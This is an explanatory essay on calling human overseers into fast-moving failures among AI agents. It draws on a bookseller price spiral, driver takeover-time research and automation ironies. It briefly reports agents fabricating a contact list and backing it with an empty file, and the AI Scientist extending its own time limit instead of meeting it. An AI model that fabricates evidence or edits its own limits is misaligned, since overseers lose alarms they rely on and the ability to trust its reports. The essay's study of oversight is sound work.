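# Calling in human overseers when AI agents interact at machine speed

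## What does it mean to call a person into a crisis among AI agents?

Human oversight is the most common safeguard for AI systems that act on their own. Somebody watches the system and steps in when it does harm or is about to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring by one or more people, who intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. The European Union's AI Act already mandates it for high-risk systems. Oversight makes sense for a system that is slow enough to watch, but it is much less clear that it works for groups of AI agents that trade, negotiate or work with one another, because they can react to each other faster than anyone can read.

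### Agents that act on other agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The model itself only produces text, which the software turns into actions such as making purchases, sending emails and editing files. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Foster distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent works out what to do while it runs, so nobody can inspect its course of action beforehand.

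A multi-agent system is any set of agents that can affect what the others do or know. They can do this without communicating directly, for example through a shared file or a public price, and they may have different owners. Reid and colleagues sort these systems by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run all of them, several organisations may have agreed on rules (as in an online marketplace), or the agents may meet on the open internet with no authority above them. In mid-2026, the firms they consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, but the components needed for agents with different owners to deal with each other were already in use. Walmart had agents from the company Pactum negotiating with its suppliers, who were still human, and large retailers ran software that changed prices many times a day in response to competitors.

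### A book for $23.7 million

A small, clear example of what can go wrong predates language models. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he kept reloading the page and worked out the cause from the ratio between the two prices.

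Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each rule is defensible on its own. Profnath's kept its copy slightly cheaper than bordeebook's. Bordeebook's is harder to explain, but Eisen guessed that it did not have the book and relied on its many good customer ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it needed a margin to buy profnath's copy and resell it.

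Run against each other, they multiply:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

So each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and after n rounds each price was 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. Prices spiral upward like this whenever the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, bordeebook's only had to exceed about 1.0017. A price starting at $100 would reach $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price was down to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much.

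Fifty-two rounds take 52 days at one round a day, but only 52 seconds at one round a second. The logic is the same at either speed, and whether a person can catch the crisis in time depends only on the pace.

Suppose one of the sellers had set an alarm for any price above $1,000. With a starting price of $100, the alarm goes off in round 10, 42 rounds before the peak. The seller then has six weeks to open the message on the daily schedule, but only 42 seconds on the one-second schedule. The time budget is the interval between the first detectable sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can prevent serious harm any longer. Machine speed is a pace too fast for a person to follow step by step. Lowering the alarm's threshold to $200 would gain only seven rounds, and the alarm would also go off for plenty of ordinary price changes.

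The case did little harm, because apparently nobody bought the book and setting a new price fixed the problem. If a purchasing program had bought the book while the price was rising, somebody would have had to get the money back.

### From the first sign to an effective act

Escalation means passing a decision or a developing problem from machines to an overseer, the person with the duty and the means to step in. It is a chain with five links. Something or someone has to detect the trouble and notify the overseer, who then has to understand what is going on, decide what to do and act. One broken link is enough to defeat the whole chain, and the delays add up. The overseer is in time only if

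detection + notification + understanding + decision + action < time budget

with each term measured as a delay from the first detectable sign.

The chain worked poorly in the book's case. The person who detected the problem had no connection with either seller. Eisen notified only the book's author, who was amused. Understanding the problem took days of reloading a web page. Neither Eisen nor the researcher could change a price, and the two sellers who could were evidently not looking. These failures did little harm because the loop ran only one round a day.

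The case was also about as easy to understand as such a case can be. Both programs followed fixed rules, and an outsider could work them out to five significant digits from a few public numbers. An agent built on a language model has no such rule to recover. Foster points out that when such a system fails, the cause may lie in a long sequence of decisions, each reasonable in its context, and the ones that mattered may be long past by the time somebody notices. A person therefore needs longer to understand the failure, while a faster pace leaves less time to respond.

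Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Such an arrangement is arguably worse than having no overseer, because everyone else believes that someone is dealing with the problem.

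### Gates and switches

The phrase "human in the loop" refers to several different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions: aviation, where a person guards against unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses are used as training data.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish more clearly between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A system with a human in the loop cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A system with a human on the loop runs by default, but the person can stop it, change its course or override its output. A small design change moves a person from one role to the other. If the software waits for a person's approval, that person is in the loop, and the software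 does nothing if they fall asleep. If it instead gives the person ten seconds to object before it acts, the person is on the loop, and the software acts even if they are asleep.

The gate protects well against a runaway loop because the loop can go no faster than the person approving each action. If each bookseller had required a person to sign off on every price change, the one-second version of the spiral could not have happened. But requiring approval that often also removes most of the reason for using agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends monitoring and checkpoints chosen by risk and reversibility.

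An approver also sees only one step at a time. Early in the spiral, bordeebook would have asked to raise its price from $127 to $161 because the competitor had raised its own, which looks like the pricing rule working as intended. And people who must approve things all day tend to stop reading them. Baum and Laux conclude that somebody who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but is not an overseer. They place real oversight on the loop, with a person who is prepared and in a position to intervene, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view.

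Calling a person into a running crisis is different from asking for approval, where the system presents a proposal and waits for an answer. In a crisis, the agents keep acting while the overseer reads, and nobody has prepared a proposal, so the overseer has to work out what is happening and then think of a remedy. Doing nothing is the safe answer to a doubtful approval request, but in a crisis it lets the damage continue. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent has already committed an irreversible action before it asks for help, the person has only been notified and has no control.

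Some events happen too fast for a person to approve or override them. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. The driver may have to confirm each lane change (a gate) and may override the choice of route (a switch), but emergency braking is over before anyone could correct it. A person can influence it only by adjusting the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. The faster a group of agents runs, the more of its behaviour people can influence only in advance.

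### Nobody at fault and nobody in charge

When a single agent fails, there is usually a faulty step to look for and an owner to call, but a failure that arises from interaction may have neither. Reid and colleagues argue that failures among agents do not decompose into failures of individual agents, and the book's price spiral is an example. Both programs did exactly what their owners had set them to do, and an auditor who examined either one alone would have found at most a missing price ceiling. The fault lay in the product of two numbers, one from each company. Each program needed only the other's latest price as input, so neither had any information about the spiral as a whole.

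Feedback loops get stranger with more agents. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market where many shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance or electricity. Each agent serves its customer faithfully throughout, but when one supplier lowers its price a little, all the agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so they all leave for the next supplier, which does the same.

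Overseers can also fail when they have plenty of time. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents then took as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for it over four days while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stepped in and ended it. The overseers had enough time and a correct diagnosis but lacked an effective way to act, because telling the agents the truth did not work as long as the file and the agents' stored memories indicated that the list existed.

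Who may act depends on who owns the agents. Inside one company, a manager can, at least in principle, shut them all down. Between companies, each owner controls only its own agents, though a marketplace may be able to suspend them all. For the book, one owner's correction happened to be enough, because the other program followed the price down just as it had followed it up. In a loop with forty sellers, removing one might make little difference. The Singapore Consensus assigns oversight across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks to the agents. That is sensible for a chain of delegated work, but two rival booksellers have no such layer. And once an agent has made a binding commitment to another company, its owner cannot withdraw it alone. Reid and colleagues note that the owner must then rely on cooperation, contractual disputes or the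 courts, none of which works at machine speed.

### What awaits the person who gets the call

Even if the alarm works and the overseer has authority over every agent involved, four difficulties remain. Engineers and psychologists knew about all of them from other kinds of automation long before AI agents existed.

The overseer may not react to the alarm. After many warnings or approval requests that needed no action, people pay less attention to new ones. This is called alert fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it in users of AI agents as "approval fatigue".

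An overseer who does react may be poorly prepared to help, because people who monitor automation instead of doing the work themselves lose awareness and skill. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. They first lose situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably come next. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that operators become less prepared for the moments when a system needs them as it becomes able to do more without them.

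The system's behaviour may also make no sense to the person looking at it. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. The two prices above a million dollars that Eisen saw on a used-book page are a fair example, and he at first took them for a joke.

Finally, handover time is the time from the call for help until the person has effective control, which comes after they pick up the phone or touch a button. With the $1,000 alarm, a bookseller on the daily schedule could have taken a month to gain control, but on the one-second schedule one minute would have been too long.

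## How long does a person need to take over?

Whether the five steps of escalation fit into the time budget depends heavily on how fast the agents act. In an invented example, monitoring software needs 5 seconds to detect a runaway loop and another 5 to alert the overseer, who then needs 40 seconds to understand the problem, 20 to decide and 10 to act. The total is 80 seconds, which would be fast for someone who was busy with something else when the alert came.

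Now let each round of the loop multiply the damage by 1.2684, the growth factor of the two booksellers' pricing programs. At one round a second, the agents complete 80 rounds before the overseer's action takes effect:

1.2684⁸⁰ ≈ 180 million

Damage that was one cent at the first sign has grown to about $1.8 million. At one round an hour, 80 seconds is only a forty-fifth of a round, so the overseer will usually finish before the agents make another move.

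For a loop that grows steadily, the time budget depends on three quantities: the duration of a round (p), the growth factor per round (g), and how many times larger than at the first sign the damage can become before it is serious (K). Then

time budget = p × ln K / ln g

With g = 1.2684 and K = 100, the budget is about 19.4 rounds, so an overseer who needs 80 seconds to take over can only handle loops whose rounds last longer than about 4.1 seconds. Raising K to 10,000 only doubles the budget, because the budget depends on the logarithm of K. Even an overseer who takes over in 40 seconds is too slow for a loop with one-second rounds, because the damage has grown about 13,500-fold by then. Slowing that loop to one round a minute gives the overseer 60 times as long. Real loops can leave less time than the formula predicts, since a single irreversible step, such as a large payment, may use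 up the whole budget.

### Takeovers at the wheel

The 80-second figure is made up. The best measurements of how long people take to step in come from automated driving, where researchers have timed them for more than a decade. Engineers grade this automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car alerts them, usually with a sound and a symbol on a display.

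Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was none, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 measured averages, the mean was 2.72 seconds.

That figure depends on the situation as well as the person. The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, people who had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took almost 20 seconds. Drivers who have more time use more of it, to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to. An overseer may likewise respond more slowly in a drill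 without time pressure than in an emergency.

Drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were about 1.4 seconds faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few studies compared these directly. They were also one second faster the second time they had to take over than the first.

This practice effect is a reason to distrust the 2.72 seconds as a guide to rare emergencies, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Newer experiments often do the same. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver went through nine takeovers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and 7 seconds before the car would have crashed. Participants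 did a memory task while they waited, but they can hardly have forgotten that a request was coming, whereas someone who oversees well-behaved agents may wait months for the first real one.

The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. But nearly all the studies used simulators, which may make people look slower, since they may hurry less when they know they cannot get hurt.

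### The slowest people decide the outcome

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, criticised designers for working from mean or median times. According to Claims Journal (2017), they put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, in ordinary motorway traffic with no emergency, and asked them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Participants needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had a second task. Stanton told The Engineer, in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, that the challenge was "accommodating the full range of response times".

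Takeover times are right-skewed, with most people responding quickly and a few taking far longer. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn that a time budget based on the mean leaves the slowest drivers too little time to avoid a crash. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their own averages because the risk of a collision depends on the outliers, the most extreme being a driver who has fallen asleep.

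Averages mislead even more when damage compounds. Suppose that nine overseers out of ten need 5 seconds to take over and the tenth needs 25, so that the mean is 7. In the one-second loop, damage grows 3.3-fold before each of the fast overseers takes over and about 380-fold before the slow one does, for an average of 41-fold. That is nearly eight times the roughly 5.3-fold growth a designer would expect from the mean delay, and almost all of the average damage comes from the slow overseer.

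### Drivers act before they understand

A driver who has put a hand on the wheel has reacted, but may not yet know what is going on. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, distinguishes between reacting and understanding the situation. The 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, drove in a simulator under several conditions. The most distracted group played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers chose the game because people find it hard to stop playing.

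After a highly distracted drive, 90% of the drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds of the request, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched the automation off within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs that a driver was aware of the situation. So for several seconds, many of these drivers were in sole control of a car on a motorway without having checked their speed or what was behind them.

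Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked which were going faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy about the number and positions of the cars stopped improving at clip lengths of 7 to 12 seconds, while their accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

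The participants were young, had no car to control and knew that a memory test would follow, so these times are only rough guides to real driving. They still show that people grasp where things are well before they grasp how things are changing. An overseer of a runaway loop mainly needs to know how things are changing, because nobody can tell from a single price whether it is about to rise sharply.

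Drivers take even longer to drive well again. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds of warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. Other work they cite suggests that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control of the vehicle.

Liang and colleagues find a similar gap in other researchers' recommendations. They define a sufficient time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the experiments they tabulate, drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.65 seconds on average, but the recommended budgets allowed another 6 seconds. About 70% of the recommended time therefore comes after the point where most studies stop measuring.

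Giving people more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds the takeover time but worsen again when the budget is unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may take a request for a false alarm if it comes long before any visible danger.

### Drivers who were already watching

Most of these experiments involve people who were doing something else. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied drivers on real roads using Level 2 systems, which require the driver to keep watching the road. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, reviewed the recordings, and kept 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car and was not about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

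Many of these drivers had noticed something without being told. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to intervene before the system disengaged. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle in front when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles kept their speeds) was shorter in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

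Physics explains some of this. Drivers intervene because a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes have taken enough speed off. The data show that a person gains formal control before effective control, even when they are watching, have a foot near the brake and chose the moment to step in. The data do not show that the drivers made matters worse, or that the automation would have done better.

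### What the car does if nobody answers

No fixed delay suits every driver, so regulators had to decide what a car should do when the person is too slow to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157*, in the version that took effect in January 2023, sets rules for automated lane keeping, a system that drives by itself at up to 130 km/h on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and where a barrier separates opposing traffic.

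When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" to the driver. It must keep driving while it waits for a response, and escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, in a safer spot than its own lane if it can change lanes, and stays there until a person moves it.

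The 10 seconds are thus the minimum time that the car keeps driving while it waits for a person to take over. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most that the manoeuvre should normally require, takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. So the car has to ask at least 19 seconds and 520 metres before the exit.

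Some problems leave no time for the driver to take over. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. Under the regulation, the car relies on the driver only for problems that can wait at least 10 seconds, and it must be able to handle even those alone.

The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a transition demand. It must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand. Any film playing on the car's own display stops when a demand is issued.

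The weak point is the driver who responds quickly without understanding the situation. To switch the system off, a driver must be in control of the steering, but no comparable check tests whether they know what the traffic around them is doing. The results of Kuehn and colleagues suggest that 10 seconds is long enough for most distracted drivers to take the controls, but too short for many of them to check the mirror and speedometer. The automatic stop protects against a driver who doesn't respond, but a hasty takeover cancels it.

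Newer rules also cover cars that may have no driver to call. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover these vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. According to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice of July 30, the draft regulation on automated driving systems counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

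### From a road to a log

Even if overseers of AI agents reacted as quickly as drivers, they would be too slow for many loops. The table applies the measured delays to the one-second loop, treating its growth as continuous.

| Delay | What took that long | Growth of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 s | Average braking response to a red stop sign, cited by Zhang and colleagues | 1.2-fold |
| 2.72 s | Average first intervention, from Zhang and colleagues | 1.9-fold |
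| 8 s | Switching off the automation, 90% of distracted drivers, from Kuehn and colleagues | 6.7-fold |
| 15 s | Checking mirror and speedometer, upper figure from Kuehn and colleagues | 35-fold |
| 25.7 s | Slowest takeover without an emergency, from Eriksson and Stanton | 450-fold |
| 80 s | The invented overseer | 180 million-fold |

A person who only has to press a stop button when an alarm sounds might manage the times in the first two rows, although software could press it sooner. Anything that requires judgment takes longer, as in the lower rows. At ten rounds a second, the damage would grow about 640-fold even in the average driver's 2.72 seconds.

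Most differences between the driver's job and the overseer's make the overseer slower. The driver is already at the controls, and the car checks this, whereas an overseer may be in a meeting or asleep. The driver controls one vehicle with a brake and a steering wheel, and has used both thousands of times. An overseer may first have to find out which agents are involved and what stopping each one would do.

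The largest difference between the driver and the overseer is probably what they see. A driver who looks up sees the road as it is now and knows from years of practice what to look for. An overseer may start from a log, a written record of what the agents have done so far, in which the important line looks like all the others. Suppose ten agents each write 50 words a second. In the 40 seconds that the hypothetical overseer had to understand the problem, the agents would add 20,000 words to the log, and the overseer, reading 240 words a minute, would get through 160 of them.

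## Why do people who only watch perform worse when they must step in?

Most drivers in the takeover experiments had let go of the wheel only minutes earlier, yet many still took control before checking their speed. An overseer of AI agents may have been watching for months before having to step in. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why such a person is likely to perform badly. Her five-page paper is an argument about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and draws on other people's studies and her own earlier work on plant operators.

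Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also take over when the automation cannot cope. These cases are rare and hard. Operators used to learn the process and keep track of it by handling the easy cases, which are now automated. A takeover also tends to happen when something is already wrong with the process. Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

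A bookseller who sets prices by hand knows roughly what the competitor charged yesterday and would stop to question a price of $1,000. One who handed pricing to a program a year ago has to work out what a normal price is before judging whether $1,000 is a mistake.

### Attention, awareness and skill

Bainbridge describes three separate problems, and an alarm solves only one of them.

Of the abilities a watcher needs, attention fails fastest. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. She concludes that people cannot monitor for rare faults by eye and need an alarm to detect them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without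 noticing what they are. The log of a group of AI agents is busy, but the same limit may still apply because almost nothing in it calls for action.

An overseer can be wide awake and still not know what a process is doing. Someone who controls the process by hand keeps an up-to-date picture of it in their head. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists mostly of conclusions and predictions that will be useful later, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over quickly must act without that picture.

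Fifteen minutes is far longer than any of the drivers' takeover times. With the booksellers' growth factor and a budget of 19.4 rounds, an overseer who needs that long to get a feel for the situation can intervene in time only if each round lasts more than about 46 seconds, even if deciding and acting take no time.

Skill fades more slowly. Bainbridge notes that when experienced operators move a process from one steady level to another, they make very few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Without practice, people lose their sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may now be inexperienced. They may set the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

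People also forget knowledge they don't use often. Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which she calls perhaps the final irony. Some operators evidently wanted to stay in practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control.

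Automation can also delay human intervention. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides it until the correction no longer works, and the person then takes over a process that is already close to its limits. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI agents can hide trouble in a similar way. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster, so an overseer who relied on that limit as an alarm would have received no warning.

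### When the automation fails in the laboratory

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this argument. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, which is a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a decision. They varied how much of the deciding the system did, then made it fail. People with less situation awareness took longer to decide after it failed. Those who had kept some control while the system was working lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was that automation had led people to process information passively instead of actively.

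That loss of awareness occurred within a single experiment, so decayed skill is unlikely to explain it. The loss also delays decisions. In the one-second loop, taking ten more seconds to decide lets the damage grow nearly elevenfold.

Other experiments gave mixed results, and a meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 of them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues liken its main finding to the way taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a runaway price, software might display the two prices, report that they are spiralling, recommend a halt or halt the trading itself.

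The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, counting two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation improved performance, −1 if every step made it worse, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

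Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people recover equally well from a failure of the lower two but significantly worse from a failure of the highest. Two of the three possible pairs then show a decline and the third is a tied pair, which gives

τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
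|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus tended to help while it worked and to hurt once it failed. But these figures measure only how consistent the direction was, so a recovery that took two seconds longer counts the same as one that took two minutes longer if both differences are significant. The pattern also had exceptions, since only five of the nine experiments on recovery found that recovery got worse with more automation, and two of the eleven on situation awareness found that awareness improved.

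The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The proposed explanation is that people who have to choose an action themselves must keep track of the situation to do so, which is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found. AI agents choose and carry out their own actions, so their overseers are in the position where performance after a failure was worse.

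More automation can still be worthwhile even if it makes overseers worse at recovering from failures. Suppose a more automated system saves $100 a day and fails once in 1,000 days. It is worth having as long as the overseer's poorer recovery adds less than $100,000 to the damage from each failure. The added damage may easily stay below that in a slow process, but in a loop that multiplies its damage every second, a short delay can push it above $100,000.

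The pooled experiments also provide little evidence about whether skills fade over months and years of monitoring. Most of the participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment, so they had no long-practised skill to lose.

### The control room where nobody got worse

Results from students doing an unfamiliar task may also be a poor guide to how professionals perform. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested people other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only an experiment with airline pilots showed the expected benefit of automation in routine work, and one showed the opposite. Only an experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant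 effect of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that "levels of automation" is a useful concept for real systems. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots switch individual functions on and off in combinations that don't fit neatly into levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. A group of agents with different permissions and owners would be at least as hard to place on one scale.

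*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of an entire plant. A computer system helped the operators carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve that should have closed stayed open. The crews' situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault.

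Wickens and colleagues replied that this was no proper test, and raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the system that was helping the operators did not. A good assistant that keeps working could easily make a plant fault easier to handle.
- The measure of awareness asked operators how important various readings were. Knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether it is open.
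- The operators' own ratings showed the out-of-the-loop problems that the theory predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to detect a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The repeated scenarios are another problem, because the theory is mainly about surprises and the crews can hardly have been surprised by a stuck valve after the first one.

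These objections weaken the claim that automation did no harm in the control room, but they do not show that it did harm. Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect carries over to complex real workplaces. The accident record provides some evidence that it does, but accidents cannot show how often operators of highly automated systems recover without trouble.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. Automation can do exactly what its designers specified and still leave the operator in trouble, for example because it is working outside the conditions the designers had in mind.

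Overseers of AI agents can face both kinds of trouble. If the agents run into a price spiral while separate monitoring software keeps working, the overseer is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, with a fault in the process and a reliable assistant. More automation in the assistant may well help in that case. But if the overseer relies on the agents' own progress reports and those reports are wrong, the assistant itself has failed, and the laboratory experiments found that people did worse in that situation.

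Other research in realistic settings supports the more hopeful part of this. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied people in a complex control environment and found that they reported less workload at higher levels of automation. Performance also varied least from person to person at the highest level. The workload finding held even during disruptions, though a disruption to the work is, again, different from a failure of the automation.

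Operators may stay more aware if they can see what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this transparency helped with automation of individual plant components. They could not replicate the benefit when the automation carried out procedures, and warned designers not to assume that it extends to more agent-like automation. The experiment did not involve language models, but it gives reason to doubt that a detailed display of agents' activity is enough to keep an overseer ready to step in.

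### Overseers of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They wrote a position paper and did not run an experiment. They base their claims about lost awareness mainly on the older research on automation. For lost skill, they also cite newer studies of people who use AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.

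That evidence is suggestive, but writing an essay with help is different from supervising agents. A study of experienced developers who oversee coding agents is more relevant. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts show how people supervise agents now, but not whether supervising has made them worse at it. To find that out, researchers would need to test the same people before and after, and preferably compare them with colleagues who had kept doing the work themselves.

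Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless oversight could change an AI system, which did not happen with older automation such as a pressure valve. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions to their output. A tired overseer, perhaps one with approval fatigue, may accept any plan that reads well. If developers then count the approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer even less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

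They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Bainbridge's account arguably offers a better answer. People learn from feedback, so they can adapt to mistakes that agents make every week but get very little practice with a failure that happens once a year.

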